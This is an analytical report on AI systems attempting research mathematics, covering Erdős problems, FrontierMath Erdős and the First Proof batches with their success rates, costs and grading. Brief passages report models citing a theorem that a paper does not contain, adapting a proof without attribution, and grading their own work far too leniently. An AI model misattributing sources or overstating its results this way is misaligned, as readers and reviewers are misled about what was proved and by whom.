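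The true rate might also be slightly higher because the team did not grade the 488 answers that failed Aletheia's own check, and some of them could have been correct. But the check seems to have been lenient, since it passed more than two wrong answers for every correct one.

On Tao's advice, the paper presents these figures prominently. Feng and colleagues observe that people who say AI is accelerating science usually cite cases where AI was quick, and leave out the time others spend checking wrong answers, finding subtle errors and searching for earlier solutions. In this trial, people had to grade 40 answers for every new result.

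### Google DeepMind's formal search

In May 2026, George Tsoukalas and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a trial that needed much less reading, because their agent searched for formal proofs and Lean could do most of the checking. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, the team ran the agent on all 353 Erdős statements then in the public library Formal Conjectures. It resolved nine of them, or 2.5 per cent.

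This is the agent that answered two versions of Problem 741. Its nine statements come from seven problems, and it unambiguously resolved only four of them (26, 125, 152 and 846). For the other three, it settled only some parts of the problem, a variant of it, or some meanings of a term in it.

Formal Conjectures splits some problems into parts and includes weaker and stronger variants taken from the commentary on Bloom's site. Each part or variant gave the agent another chance to succeed, even if the main problem stayed open. The list also reflected what contributors had chosen to formalize rather than what mattered most, and it probably favours problems that are easy to state with Mathlib's definitions.

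Dividing four by 353 gives 1.1 per cent, which is too low as a rate per problem because the list must contain fewer different problems than its 353 statements.

Aletheia often chose an unintended meaning of a problem, which an agent working from a formal statement cannot do. Someone can still misinterpret the problem when writing the formal statement, but a reader only has to check that statement once for all the systems that attempt it.

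The same team used AI to translate 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences into Lean, and *OEIS Open* later used them to test language models. Adamczewski and Bloom call the mathematical significance of these conjectures uncertain, so solving one would mean less than solving a well-known Erdős problem.

### FrontierMath Erdős

Bloom had criticised the use of his site as a measure of AI progress, because its problems differ so much in difficulty, importance and the effort people have put into them. For FrontierMath Erdős, he chose only those that seemed the hardest and most interesting of the 652 open problems. Each had to be one whose solution, if found by a person, would merit a paper in a high-level journal and interest many people in the field. He set no upper limit on difficulty and no target number of problems, and ended up with 68 conjectures from 65 problems.

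Adamczewski and Bloom published the first scores in September 2026. They gave each of five models one attempt at each conjecture, with at most $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time. The models could run code, delegate work to subagents and consult a collection of 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier, but had no internet access. An attempt succeeded only if it produced a Lean proof or disproof that passed Comparator.

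A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures, or 3 per cent. Two older OpenAI models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, resolved none. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, also resolved none.

One of Astra's successes was a proof for Problem 126, which concerns how many primes divide at least one of the sums of pairs drawn from n different whole numbers. For 1, 2 and 3, the sums are 3, 4 and 5, so the primes are 2, 3 and 5. In 1934 Erdős and Paul Turán proved that the number of primes grows at least as fast as log n, and Erdős later asked for a proof that it grows faster. Astra proved that it grows at least as fast as a fixed power of n, a far stronger result. For a million numbers, log n is about 14, while the square root of n, one example of a fixed power, is 1,000.

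The other success was a disproof of the conjecture in Problem 74, which concerns nearly bipartite networks. A network is bipartite if two colours are enough to give linked points different colours. Suppose that, for any n points of an infinite network, removing a few of the links between them leaves a bipartite network, and that the number removed grows very slowly with n. Erdős, András Hajnal and Endre Szemerédi suspected that such a network could still need infinitely many colours, however slow the growth. Astra proved that three colours are enough if the growth is slow enough.

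The score of 2 per cent depends on a price correction. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Adamczewski and Bloom measured its spending at the prices of GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra turned out to cost about twice as much, and attempts that should have stopped at $300 had used $545 to $572. They therefore counted only successes that cost at most $300 at the actual prices. This excluded a $405 disproof of Problem 1, which would have raised the score to 4 per cent. The correction is imperfect because the model planned its work around a larger budget than the one it was judged on.

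### Repeated attempts at the same conjectures

Adamczewski and Bloom also made many less systematic attempts with the same version of Astra, often with larger budgets or a different set-up. Across all attempts, including the benchmark run, Astra resolved five of the 68 conjectures at least once.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
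| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1 is probably the oldest open Erdős problem, since Erdős dated it to 1931, when he was 18. It concerns sets of numbers in which every choice of members has a different sum. The first four powers of two, {1, 2, 4, 8}, have this property, and so does {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest member is slightly smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest member of such a set of n numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. Before Astra's proof, the best construction had brought the fraction down to about 0.22. Astra proved that it can be as small as one likes, so the conjecture is false.

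The table shows that Astra's success rate varied from problem to problem. It succeeded in all ten attempts at each of problems 74 and 126, but in only four of ten at each of problems 1, 548 and 571. It also completed 172 attempts at 56 of the other conjectures, between two and five at each, and all of them failed. These results don't fit the idea that every problem has the same small chance of being solved, or that a few are always solved and the rest never are.

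Astra may still have been capable of solving some of those 56 problems. If it solves a problem in one attempt out of three, it has about a 30 per cent chance of failing three times in a row. But with this many failures, it can't have had a fair chance of solving most of them.

All the successes that cost $300 or less were on problems 74 and 126, so a second benchmark run with the same model and budget would probably have resolved the same two conjectures. Larger budgets and repeated attempts led to more resolved conjectures, but the budget and the number of attempts varied together, so it is hard to tell which helped more.

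Repeated attempts at a problem the model has already solved can also produce a stronger theorem. After a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom think the four proofs for Problem 126 contain three distinct arguments, which show that the number of primes grows at least as fast as n^(1/8), n^(1/3) and n^(1/2) respectively. The last result is much stronger than the others, but the benchmark would count any of them as one success. The six disproofs for Problem 74 also seem to contain three different arguments, while the two for Problem 1 are essentially the same.

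### The cost of a success

In the benchmark run, Astra's two successes cost $218 and $247, and its 66 failures cost $300 each within the official budget. The total was about $20,000, or about $10,000 per success. Adamczewski and Bloom reasonably suggest that this may be a modest price for resolving an important open problem.

All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each of the five conjectures resolved. The 14 successful attempts cost only about $4,600, roughly 2 per cent of the total, and the cheapest successes on each of the five conjectures cost about $1,600 combined. A company could therefore have truthfully announced that five important Erdős problems were solved for $1,600, while leaving out more than 99 per cent of the spending.

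An average cost per success is also a poor guide to the cost of solving any single problem. All six attempts at Problem 74 succeeded, at an average cost of about $160 each. Most of the other conjectures were not solved with any amount Adamczewski and Bloom tried, so spending $10,000, or even $44,000, doesn't guarantee a solution to a particular conjecture.

The computing cost also excludes the work people do after a success. Lean guarantees that the five results are correct, but Bloom had to work out how the proofs relate to existing mathematics. While trying to understand the disproof of Problem 1, he restated it in terms of lattices (regular grids of points) and found this version more natural. He considers the proof for Problem 571 the hardest of the five and expects that understanding it properly will take some time.

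### How much two successes in 68 can establish

A rate based on two successes is very uncertain. Suppose that the 68 conjectures are a sample from a larger supply of similarly hard problems, and that Astra has the same overall chance p of resolving a problem drawn from it. The probability of exactly k successes is then

C(68, k) p^k (1 − p)^(68 − k)

where C(68, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the 68. If p is about 0.4 per cent, the chance of two or more successes is only about one in 40. If p is about 10 per cent, the chance of two or fewer is about the same. The usual 95 per cent confidence interval for the success rate is the range between these values, from roughly 0.4 to 10 per cent. At $300 an attempt, the cost per success could then be anywhere between about $3,000 and $75,000.

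The error bars on Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark page are much narrower because they show one standard error, about 2 percentage points either way. Doubling the standard error is a common way to estimate a 95 per cent interval, but here it would put the lower end below zero, which the exact calculation above avoids.

Even the wider interval is a little too narrow, because the conjectures are not fully independent. Seven of them concern Sidon sets, in which all sums of pairs are different. A single idea might settle all seven, although Bloom would find that surprising. Three more are the possible answers to the Hadwiger–Nelson problem, so proving one would disprove the other two.

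By the same method, the true success rate of the four models that scored zero could be as high as about 5 per cent. A single run is therefore weak evidence that they are worse than Astra at hard problems in general. The repeated runs are better evidence about problems 74 and 126, which Astra solved every time and each of the other models failed in its single attempt.

By 29 October 2026, the benchmark page listed 17 of the 68 conjectures (25 per cent) as solved, many of them in OpenAI's October release. This percentage is not a score for any model, because it counts solutions by anyone, with any budget and any number of attempts, whether or not AI was involved. The solutions do show that some of the conjectures Astra failed to resolve could be solved. The percentage is useful to a journal editor who cares only whether a problem is solved, but someone choosing a model would learn more from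 a new run under the original rules.

### The denominator of OpenAI's October release

OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026, with 372 results from about 4,000 problems, had a far wider scope than the other trials. The problems came from most of the broad areas of mathematics, but OpenAI did not explain in its announcement how it chose them. It may have favoured famous problems or problems that looked suitable for the model, and these choices would affect the success rate differently.

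The rate also depends on what counts as a success. OpenAI counts 63 per cent of the 372 problems as fully solved. Leech and colleagues report that it also claims to have solved special cases of another 27 per cent.

| What counts as a success | Approximate number | Share of 4,000 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Any published result | 372 | 9.3% |
| A full solution or a solved special case | 335 | 8.4% |
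| A full solution | 234 | 5.9% |
| A result with a complete Lean proof by 10 October | 156 | 3.9% |

The 5.9 per cent figure is closest to what most people mean by solving an open problem. The 3.9 per cent figure is more cautious but not a better estimate, because it excludes results without a Lean proof, most of which are probably correct. Later withdrawals and repairs affected too few papers to change the overall picture.

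A partial result can be more important than many full solutions. The proof that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros in part of the region where they might have been was at most partial progress on the Riemann hypothesis. But TechSpot quotes Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University as writing that a person who had done it would get "an instant Fields Medal, no questions asked". In a count of successes, this proof has no more weight than a solution to a special case of an obscure problem.

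The results also include apparent proofs for 90 of the 500 open problems that an AI ranked as most important. If the proofs are correct, the model solved at least 18 per cent of those it tried, three times its rate of full solutions on the whole list. This may be because important problems tend to have a large literature to build on, so they are not always the hardest for a model. OpenAI may also have used more computing on them, as it seems to have done for the result on the zeta function.

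Leech and colleagues contrast the 9 per cent with the 45 per cent success rate that OpenAI had reported in an earlier announcement. On the October list, 45 per cent would have meant about 1,800 solved problems. A company would get a higher rate from a shorter list of promising problems, from more computing per problem, or from counting a problem as solved after one success in many attempts, so the fall does not have to mean that the model got worse. The two rates are comparable only if the problems, the computing budget and the definition of success were similar, so the 45 per cent is of little use to someone who does not know all three.

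The failures also raise the cost of these results. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that the average published result used $100 to $1,000 of computing. If the model spent as much on each failure, a full solution cost 17 times that, or about $1,700 to $17,000. The failed October attempts could have cost less if the model gave up early, but nobody has published their average cost. Astra's $10,000 per success in FrontierMath Erdős is within this range, but that may be a coincidence.

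### Why the rates do not form a ranking

| Trial | Problems | System and limits | Checking | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aletheia, December 2025 | All 700 listed as open on Bloom's site | Agent built on Gemini Deep Think, run for one week | Its own check, then mathematicians | 5 new results (0.7%) |
| DeepMind's formal search, May 2026 | All 353 Erdős statements then in Formal Conjectures | Agent that searches for formal proofs | Lean | 9 statements (2.5%) |
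| FrontierMath Erdős, September 2026 | 68 conjectures that Bloom chose for interest and difficulty | GPT-6 Astra, $300 and 72 hours per conjecture | Lean | 2 conjectures (3%) |
| OpenAI's release, October 2026 | About 4,000 from many fields | Internal model, about three hours of ChatGPT Pro per published result | Lean for about 42% of the results at first | 234 full solutions (6%) |

The percentages in the last column rise with each trial, but graphing them as progress would be meaningless because the problems, the budgets and the definition of success changed along with the models.

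Success rates can rank two systems in the wrong order if the systems tried problems of different difficulty. For example, a weak system might solve 4 per cent of minor problems and no major ones, while a strong system solves 30 per cent of minor problems and 3 per cent of major ones. On a list of 650 minor and 50 major problems, the weak system would solve 26 of the 700, or 3.7 per cent. If the strong system tried only major problems, it would score 3 per cent and rank lower, despite being better at both kinds. For the same reason, Astra's 3 per cent on Bloom's hardest problems is more impressive than a somewhat higher rate on the whole site would be.

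Definitions of success can be just as misleading. Aletheia gave technically correct answers to 9 per cent of its problems, but most of those answers were to questions Erdős had not meant to ask. OpenAI also published results on 9 per cent of its problems, but it counted most of those results as full solutions.

The trials also differ in who ran them. Google DeepMind and OpenAI tested their own systems and decided what to publish. Epoch AI, which does not make any of the models tested in FrontierMath Erdős, used published code and a published list of problems. A company's own figures can be accurate, as Feng and colleagues' frank account of Aletheia suggests. But readers of OpenAI's release have to trust the company about the number of problems and what it counted as an attempt.

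Aletheia and Astra can be compared fairly safely because their trials shared some problems. Nearly all of Bloom's 65 problems must have been among the 700 that Aletheia tried in December 2025, since they were still open in August 2026. Aletheia therefore solved none of them, while Astra resolved two within its $300 budget and five with more money and more attempts. Bloom's list could not include any problem Aletheia had already solved, but this probably did not lower Aletheia's score, because none of its five new results came close to his standard of a paper in a high-level journal. Astra also had to write its proofs in Lean, while Aletheia did not. Astra, the newer system, was clearly better at these problems, although some of the improvement may have come from a larger budget rather than a better model.

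## Tests on unpublished problems with known solutions

When GPT-6 Astra failed on 66 of the conjectures that Adamczewski and Bloom set it, nobody could tell whether it had missed a proof it could have found or whether no such proof exists. Testing a model on solved problems removes this doubt, but the model may have seen a published solution. First Proof, a project of university mathematicians, avoids both difficulties by using problems whose solutions are still private.

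*First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and nine colleagues, 2026) calls for questions that a mathematician encountered in their own research and then solved, and whose answers have never appeared online or in a talk. Most of the questions are lemmas from longer papers. The answers are proofs, so experts have to grade them.

### The February experiment

On 5 February 2026 the founders published ten questions with encrypted copies of their own answers, each about five pages or less. Anyone could try any system on the questions until the answers were released on 13 February. The founders did not check how much people helped the systems, set no grading scheme, and warned readers not to treat the questions as a benchmark.

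Just before publication they had given the questions to GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think, then the best public models. The models gave essentially correct answers to only two of the ten questions. One of the two, a method for a problem in numerical computing, was faster than the solution by Tammy Kolda, who wrote the question. She then searched the literature and found the main idea in an existing paper, which the model had not cited. The answers to the other eight had gaps or false steps, or dealt with an easier question. Lauren Williams of Harvard, for example, had asked for a random process that settles into a particular distribution, and had ruled out trivial constructions. The models offered a trivial one, a standard recipe that works for any distribution.

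The AI companies did better with systems that the public could not use. OpenAI used a model that was still in training, which solved problems 9 and 10 first and, in OpenAI's estimation, at least three more as training continued, so the results come from several versions of the model. OpenAI published attempts at all ten problems as soon as the deadline had passed. Although it had consulted experts before the deadline, it misjudged its proof for Problem 2, one of its six most promising, as probably right. Six days later, in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI withdrew that judgement because of the founders' commentary and analysis by outsiders. It then listed five proofs (4, 5, 6, 9 and 10) as having a high chance of being correct, with several others still under review.

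Google DeepMind entered Aletheia, the agent it had tried on 700 Erdős problems two months earlier, in FirstProof. In *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) pasted in the questions unchanged and did not interact with the agent until it had finished. They ran two versions, which both offered solutions to the same six of the ten problems. By the majority opinion of the experts they consulted, one version got four right and the other five. The team then chose the better answer to each problem, which gave the published score of six.

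On Problem 8, five of the seven experts accepted Aletheia's proof and two did not. All seven broadly agreed about the mathematics, but they disagreed about how much detail a paper could omit and still be accepted by a journal "after minor revisions", which was the closest the founders had come to setting a pass mark.

If all these judgements are right, OpenAI and Google together solved eight of the ten problems, though neither solved more than six. The rules were too loose for the results to show much about either system. Feng, Jung and colleagues could not tell whether a result still counts as autonomous if an expert asks the model to clarify a step. They also thought the rules allowed experts to pick the best of many attempts, which they called a potentially huge advantage. OpenAI's staff had asked their model for some clarifications and had sometimes picked the best of several attempts.

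### How the organisers ran the second batch

For the second batch, the organisers took over the testing and grading. Contributors had to supply a complete solution of at most eight pages, and could discuss the problem with an AI system only if its provider kept no data. Before any test, each also wrote a statement about what was new in the proof and how hard it had been. In *First Proof, Second Proof*, Gilbert, a participant, puts the number of candidate questions at about 20.

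In late April the contributors tried their problems on several public models, including versions of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, with a 30-minute limit. None of them solved any of the ten problems the organisers eventually chose.

The organisers then ran four systems on rented servers. Each received one file with all ten problems and had 24 hours to answer, and nobody could intervene. Only public models were allowed, which excluded Aletheia and the full version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos (Castelvecchi, 2026, *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*). We can therefore infer little from the results about the strongest systems that existed in June.

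Thirty experts met at Harvard on 4 and 5 June to referee the answers double blind. Each submission carried an animal's name instead of the system's and went to two or three referees. They could rate it essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions, or fit only for rejection. The first two ratings counted as a pass. To separate minor from major errors, the organisers asked referees whether they would trust a specialist to make the correction without checking it. The organisers also ruled that a correct and comprehensible proof could not be rated below minor revisions, however bad its writing or citations.

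Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* calls the line for minor revisions somewhat murky, but the referees seldom disagreed about it. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tabulates every recommendation, and only one of the 39 submissions had referees on both sides of the pass mark. That is far more agreement than there was on Aletheia's proof in February, probably because these referees had a definition to work with.

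### The June results

| System | Main model | Passes out of 10 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $4,799 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro without a harness | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | $1,014 |

Tao, who has praised this batch, was a principal investigator for the UCLA entry. That harness got passing grades on the same five problems as the bare model, at 41 times the cost. ProofCouncil, in which other models check and advise GPT-5.5 Pro, solved two problems that the bare model failed. It gave no answer to Problem 6 because OpenAI's servers kept returning errors, and the organisers think it plausible that it would otherwise have passed. Technical faults also spoiled part of Momus's run.

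ProofCouncil's solution to Problem 5 impressed the referees most. The problem concerns a randomly disturbed heat equation with an extra push wherever the temperature is exactly zero, and asks whether the system can have more than one long-run equilibrium. The push is too irregular for the classical methods. Three mathematicians with complementary expertise had taken four to five weeks to prove that it cannot. ProofCouncil proved the same result for $313 by a different route, and also established a stronger intermediate result. All three referees rated the proof essentially flawless. The other three systems failed. GPT-5.5 Pro claimed a complete proof but cited a theorem as holding everywhere when it holds only *almost* everywhere, an error that the organisers thought a non-specialist would struggle to find.

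Problem 2 is a variant of a question about paper Möbius bands. Richard Schwartz of Brown University had recently proved that a strip of paper one unit wide must be longer than √3 to form a smooth Möbius band that does not pass through itself. For First Proof, he replaced the paper with a surface made of triangles that may stretch and shrink in certain ways, so that nobody could simply quote his theorem. He expected a good graduate student who knew his proof could solve the new problem fairly quickly, while someone who didn't know it might need years.

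Three systems solved it by translating Schwartz's proof. Two of them did not cite his paper, although they reused his labels T, B, D and H, and one adapted passages almost line by line. GPT-5.5 Pro cited it only as background to a different part of the argument. According to *First Proof Second Batch*, a journal would probably have rejected ProofCouncil's paper at once for its borrowing if a person had submitted it. All three solutions passed because the rules put correctness first. The passes are good evidence that the systems can find and adapt a relevant proof, but weak evidence that they could have come up with Schwartz's idea.

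Referees flagged missing or incorrect references in more than half of the submissions. The worst case was in Problem 4, where Larry Guth of MIT had asked for a proof about stretching one four-dimensional box over another without enlarging the area of any surface inside it. GPT-5.5 Pro deduced the result from a practically identical theorem, which it attributed to one of Guth's own papers, but the paper contains no such theorem.

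No system solved Problem 4, and the organisers describe the result as a complete failure. That is slightly harsh on ProofCouncil, whose $951 attempt openly marked the main result as unproved and, according to the referees, made non-trivial progress beyond the literature. The UCLA harness proved a weaker theorem, and Momus's answer began with two false inequalities.

The time people had spent on a problem was a poor guide to whether a model could solve it. Guth spent about two weeks on his proof, using a third of his working time. Problem 6, about whether certain elements of a lattice can be split into smaller ones, came from four to five months of serious work by two mathematicians, yet GPT-5.5 Pro solved it for $11. This comparison somewhat overstates the model's advantage, since the pair also had to discover which statement they could prove. Williams told Castelvecchi that the problems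 the models failed to solve were not clearly harder than the others, but tended to be further from anything in the literature.

### What a pass meant

The organisers could not always say what a complete answer was, even when they had a solution. In Problem 3, m tossed coins each land heads with probability p, and their weights add up to 1. The task is to find every p for which the total weight of the heads is at least p with probability at least p, whatever the weights. This condition fails for p = 0.4, for example. With three equal weights, at least two coins must land heads for the total to reach 0.4, and the chance of that is 3(0.4)²(0.6) + (0.4)³ = 35.2 per cent.

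The contributors, Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov, could prove the inequality for every p up to 10^(−46). They suspected that it holds up to 1/3, but thought that proving this might be as hard as settling a conjecture that has been open for almost 40 years. ProofCouncil showed that the inequality fails for every p between 1/3 and 1 except 1/2. It also proved the inequality for all fractions of the form 1/k, and for those of the form 2/k with k at least 6, which appears to be new. It did not prove the contributors' result. The referees reasonably passed this solution, although neither ProofCouncil nor the contributors had answered the question in full.

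Good grading takes a lot of expert time. Abouzaid, quoted by Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, listed "how hard it is to check these solutions" among the batch's main findings. Referees often complained that the AI proofs gave too much detail on routine steps and too little on difficult ones, sometimes only appealing to "standard arguments".

Teams that cannot assemble 30 experts may use a model to grade the answers, which is less reliable. In September, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, most of them at UCLA, ran a new harness called Ansatz on the June problems and recorded ten passes out of ten. A model did the grading, and it passed a partial answer to Problem 3. The harness found its proof for Problem 4 only after an operator intervened, and no expert had graded that proof. The published solutions had been online for three months, although the agents could not search the web.

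The team also tested how strict such grading is. When the agents that wrote the arguments reviewed their own work, they rejected 3 of 831 submissions. A fresh copy of the model then re-read 206 of the accepted submissions and rejected 20, or about 10 per cent. The team did not choose those 206 at random, so this is not an estimate of the overall error rate, but the agents were clearly far too lenient with their own work.

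### The third batch

By October the page limit for the contributors' proofs had risen to 12. Five systems took part, and First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists the models they used. Thirty experts scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. Correctness scores ranged from −1 to 1, and a solution counted as correct if its average was at least 0.5.

| System | Main model | Correct out of 10 | Cost |
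|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra and others | 9 | $1,888 |
| GPT-6 Astra without a harness | GPT-6 Astra | 7 | $36 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 | Not in the announcement |
| Siege (Anthropic) | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 | Not in the announcement |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 0 | About $2,000 |

The scores and costs come from First Proof's press release (2026) and the survey by Jiang and colleagues. Astra's seven solutions cost about $5 each, including the cost of its three failures. ProofCouncil's two extra solutions cost more than $900 each. A harness does not always help. MerLean also used Astra but solved three fewer problems than Astra did on its own.

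Humanize was the first entrant with an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run. All its answers contained major errors, and reviewers thought it generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading public model of December 2025. This suggests that open models are further behind in research mathematics than on general benchmarks, where Epoch AI had measured a lag of roughly four months. But this was one model in one harness, and a better harness might have improved its answers. First Proof plans to test open-weight systems separately in early 2027 to learn how they fail.

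Citations had improved since June, though from a low level. Reviewers judged them adequate in four of Astra's ten solutions and in seven of ProofCouncil's. Exposition was still weak. ProofCouncil got full marks for exposition on four problems, but its average exposition score was negative on about a third. Mathematicians who use these systems will often get a correct proof that they have to rewrite and add references to before publishing.

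Because wrong proofs waste the reader's time, the new scoring could give them less than zero, while a blank page or an openly partial answer scored zero for correctness. If a correct proof earns 1 and a wrong one −1, submitting a proof raises the expected score only if it is more likely right than wrong. Siege declined to answer five problems and got three of the other five right. The headline count treats a blank the same as a confident false proof, but a mathematician who has to read the output is much better off with three correct proofs out of five submitted than three out of ten.

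### How known, short solutions favour the models

Astra solved 70 per cent of the October problems for a few dollars each. A pre-release version of the same model scored 3 per cent on FrontierMath Erdős, with a budget of up to $300 per conjecture. Part of the gap may come from having to write proofs in Lean, but most of it probably comes from the choice of problems. Every First Proof problem has a proof of at most 12 pages that somebody found with existing methods, while an open conjecture may have no such proof.

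The founders introduced the page limit because of the models' technical limitations. They acknowledged that many of the February questions were too minor to publish on their own, and that the main results of the source papers were beyond the systems of the time. The page limit has since more than doubled, so the bias is shrinking, but a success rate on 12-page problems still cannot be applied to research as a whole.

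A problem's wording can also help the system. Four of the ten June problems stated the result to be proved, whereas a researcher usually must first work out whether a statement is true. On problems 1 and 8, which left the answer open, Momus tried to prove the wrong answer. The June prompt for GPT-5.5 Pro also included an instruction not to stop until it had a complete proof, which makes sense only if a proof exists.

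The same choice of problems also makes the comparison with people misleading. No human took the test, although Castelvecchi's headline says that humans outperform AI on it. Each contributor picked a problem they had already solved, so the human score was bound to be perfect. Nobody knows how many of the ten problems a specialist in each field could have solved in 24 hours.

### How screening works against the models

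If organisers drop the problems that current models can solve, the rest are harder than the original pool, and a new model gets no credit for the easy ones it could have solved. This effect was probably modest in the second batch. The organisers report discarding only two problems during screening, both because a model had found that the answer followed quickly from the literature. If they had kept both and ProofCouncil had solved them, its score would have been 8 out of 12 (67 per cent) instead of 6 out of 10 (60 per cent). Contributors may also have held back problems they thought were too easy for a model, but there is no count of those.

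Screening can also distort the comparison between systems. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the base model for Momus, had already failed all ten June problems. The contributors had not tried the problems on GPT-5.5 Pro, the base model for the other three systems, because its provider would not guarantee zero data retention. They had tried weaker models from the GPT family, so the screening put both families at a disadvantage, but probably a larger one for Gemini. Because of this handicap and the technical faults, Momus's single pass is a poor measure of how far Gemini was behind.

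The founders screened the February questions less strictly. They tried about 20 on public models, mainly to check whether the models could interpret them and whether an answer was already in print, and kept some that the models could solve. This is another reason not to treat the three batches as a single series.

### What ten problems can show

The exact method used earlier for FrontierMath Erdős gives a 95 per cent interval of about 55 to almost 100 per cent for ProofCouncil's success rate in October. The interval is 35 to 93 per cent for Astra alone and 0 to 31 per cent for Humanize, which solved nothing.

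All the systems tried the same problems, so we can also compare them problem by problem. ProofCouncil solved three that Astra failed, and Astra solved one, on geodesic boundaries, that ProofCouncil failed. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur in 10 cases out of 16, so the October results are very weak evidence that the harness helps. The evidence is slightly stronger if we include June, when ProofCouncil also beat its base model.

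Progress between the batches is just as uncertain. First Proof announced in October that ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model had each solved two more problems than in June. Based on the decisions published in June, ProofCouncil's score rose by three, from six to nine, so the announcement may include credit for Problem 6. With ten problems per batch, gains of this size could easily be luck, and Jiang and colleagues advise against pooling the batches because both the problems and the scoring had changed. These scores alone do not establish that the models improved over the summer, though other evidence leaves little doubt that they did.

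The most quotable figures count a problem as solved if any system solved it. This gives seven out of ten for June and ten out of ten for October, but it selects the best result for each problem after refereeing, so adding another system can raise the score but never lower it. In June, 17 of the 39 submissions passed, or 44 per cent. In October, the five systems together produced 23 solutions out of a possible 50, or 46 per cent.

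The combined score shows how many problems at least one system solved, not what a user would get. ProofCouncil and GPT-5.5 Pro together accounted for all seven June solutions and cost about $3,300 to run. A mathematician who did not know in advance that these two would be enough would have had to run all four systems for about $9,100, and then find the 17 acceptable proofs among the 39 without a panel of referees.

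## Which mathematical tasks suit the models

The parts of mathematics that are hard for the models differ from those that are hard for people. In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, Gowers (2026) argued in August that the models could not yet be better than all humans at every part of mathematics, because they work so fast that such an advantage would have produced a flood of results. Eight weeks later OpenAI released 372 results in one day, so the argument is now weaker. But the models' abilities are still uneven, and there is much better evidence about some tasks than about others.

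### Long lists of neglected problems

Many problems stay open because nobody wants to spend weeks on each of several hundred minor questions. A model can keep working through such questions however dull they are, and each attempt costs little. Tao told Quanta Magazine in April that models are "very good at scouring big lists of problems for low-hanging fruit", work he called tedious and thankless.

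In early 2025 Tao and three colleagues tried 67 problems with AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model writes programs and keeps improving the best ones. AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known answer for 23 problems, matched it for 36 and fell short on the other eight. Javier Gómez-Serrano, one of the four, thinks an expert could have found any one of these results in a few months. The team needed a day or two for each, often in fields they didn't know well.

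Google DeepMind's formal search resolved nine of 353 Erdős statements. It did better on a more obscure list, proving 44 of 492 conjectures about whole-number sequences (9 per cent), according to *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026). A much simpler agent, which only alternated between writing a proof and checking it in Lean, resolved the same nine Erdős statements but cost more on the hardest ones. Most of the ability therefore seems to come from the language model and the checker, and the elaborate search mainly saves money.

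### Methods from other fields

A mathematician usually knows the literature of one or two fields well, while developers train a model on papers from all of them. The model can therefore try a method where specialists would not think to use it. Roman Sauer gives an example in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). A favourite trick of his is to replace a manifold (a curved space) with an object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave in the long run. Sauer, who knows the trick as well as anyone, was stunned to find it, along with two papers that use it, in OpenAI's October solutions to two problems that he thought "could not be farther apart".

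People can build on such a connection quickly once they have seen it. Mathematicians substantially improved OpenAI's unit distance result within weeks, and Quanta Magazine reports that related techniques solved other important problems within days.

The model succeeded on Erdős Problem 1196 by starting differently from everybody else. In 1966 Erdős and his co-authors asked about primitive sets, which are sets of numbers in which no member divides another. They wanted to know whether the sum of 1/(a log a) over all members a is at most 1, plus an error that shrinks to zero as the smallest member grows.

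*AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reports that people who had tried the problem began by restating it in terms of probability. GPT-5.4 Pro left it in its original form, but Tao pointed out that the model's solution contains an implicit link between whole numbers and probability.

The link comes from an old identity. If you take the logarithm of the prime for every prime power that divides n, the logarithms add up to log n. For example, the prime powers that divide 12 are 2, 4 and 3, and log 2 + log 2 + log 3 = log 12. Dividing each term by log 12 gives 28, 28 and 44 per cent, which can serve as the probabilities of a random step from 12 to 12/2, 12/4 or 12/3.

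A walk of such steps leads from a huge number down to 1. Each number on the walk divides all the earlier ones, so the walk can visit at most one member of a primitive set. The chances of visiting the different members therefore add up to at most 1. With a suitable random starting point, the chance of visiting a large number a is almost exactly 1/(a log a), which gives the bound Erdős wanted.

Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford, an expert on primitive sets, compared the solution to a chess opening that people had overlooked because of "human aesthetics and convention". Specialists learn from one another how to begin, so they may all get stuck in the same place. A model trained on the same papers could easily have picked up the same habit, and this one success does not show how often models avoid it.

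### Objects that are cheap to check

Some problems ask for an object that a computer can test in seconds, however long it takes to find. A model can propose candidates, or write programs that do, and use the test results to improve them without a person having to check the failed ones. Liu notes that systems such as AlphaEvolve work best when the goal is a number that a program can compute.

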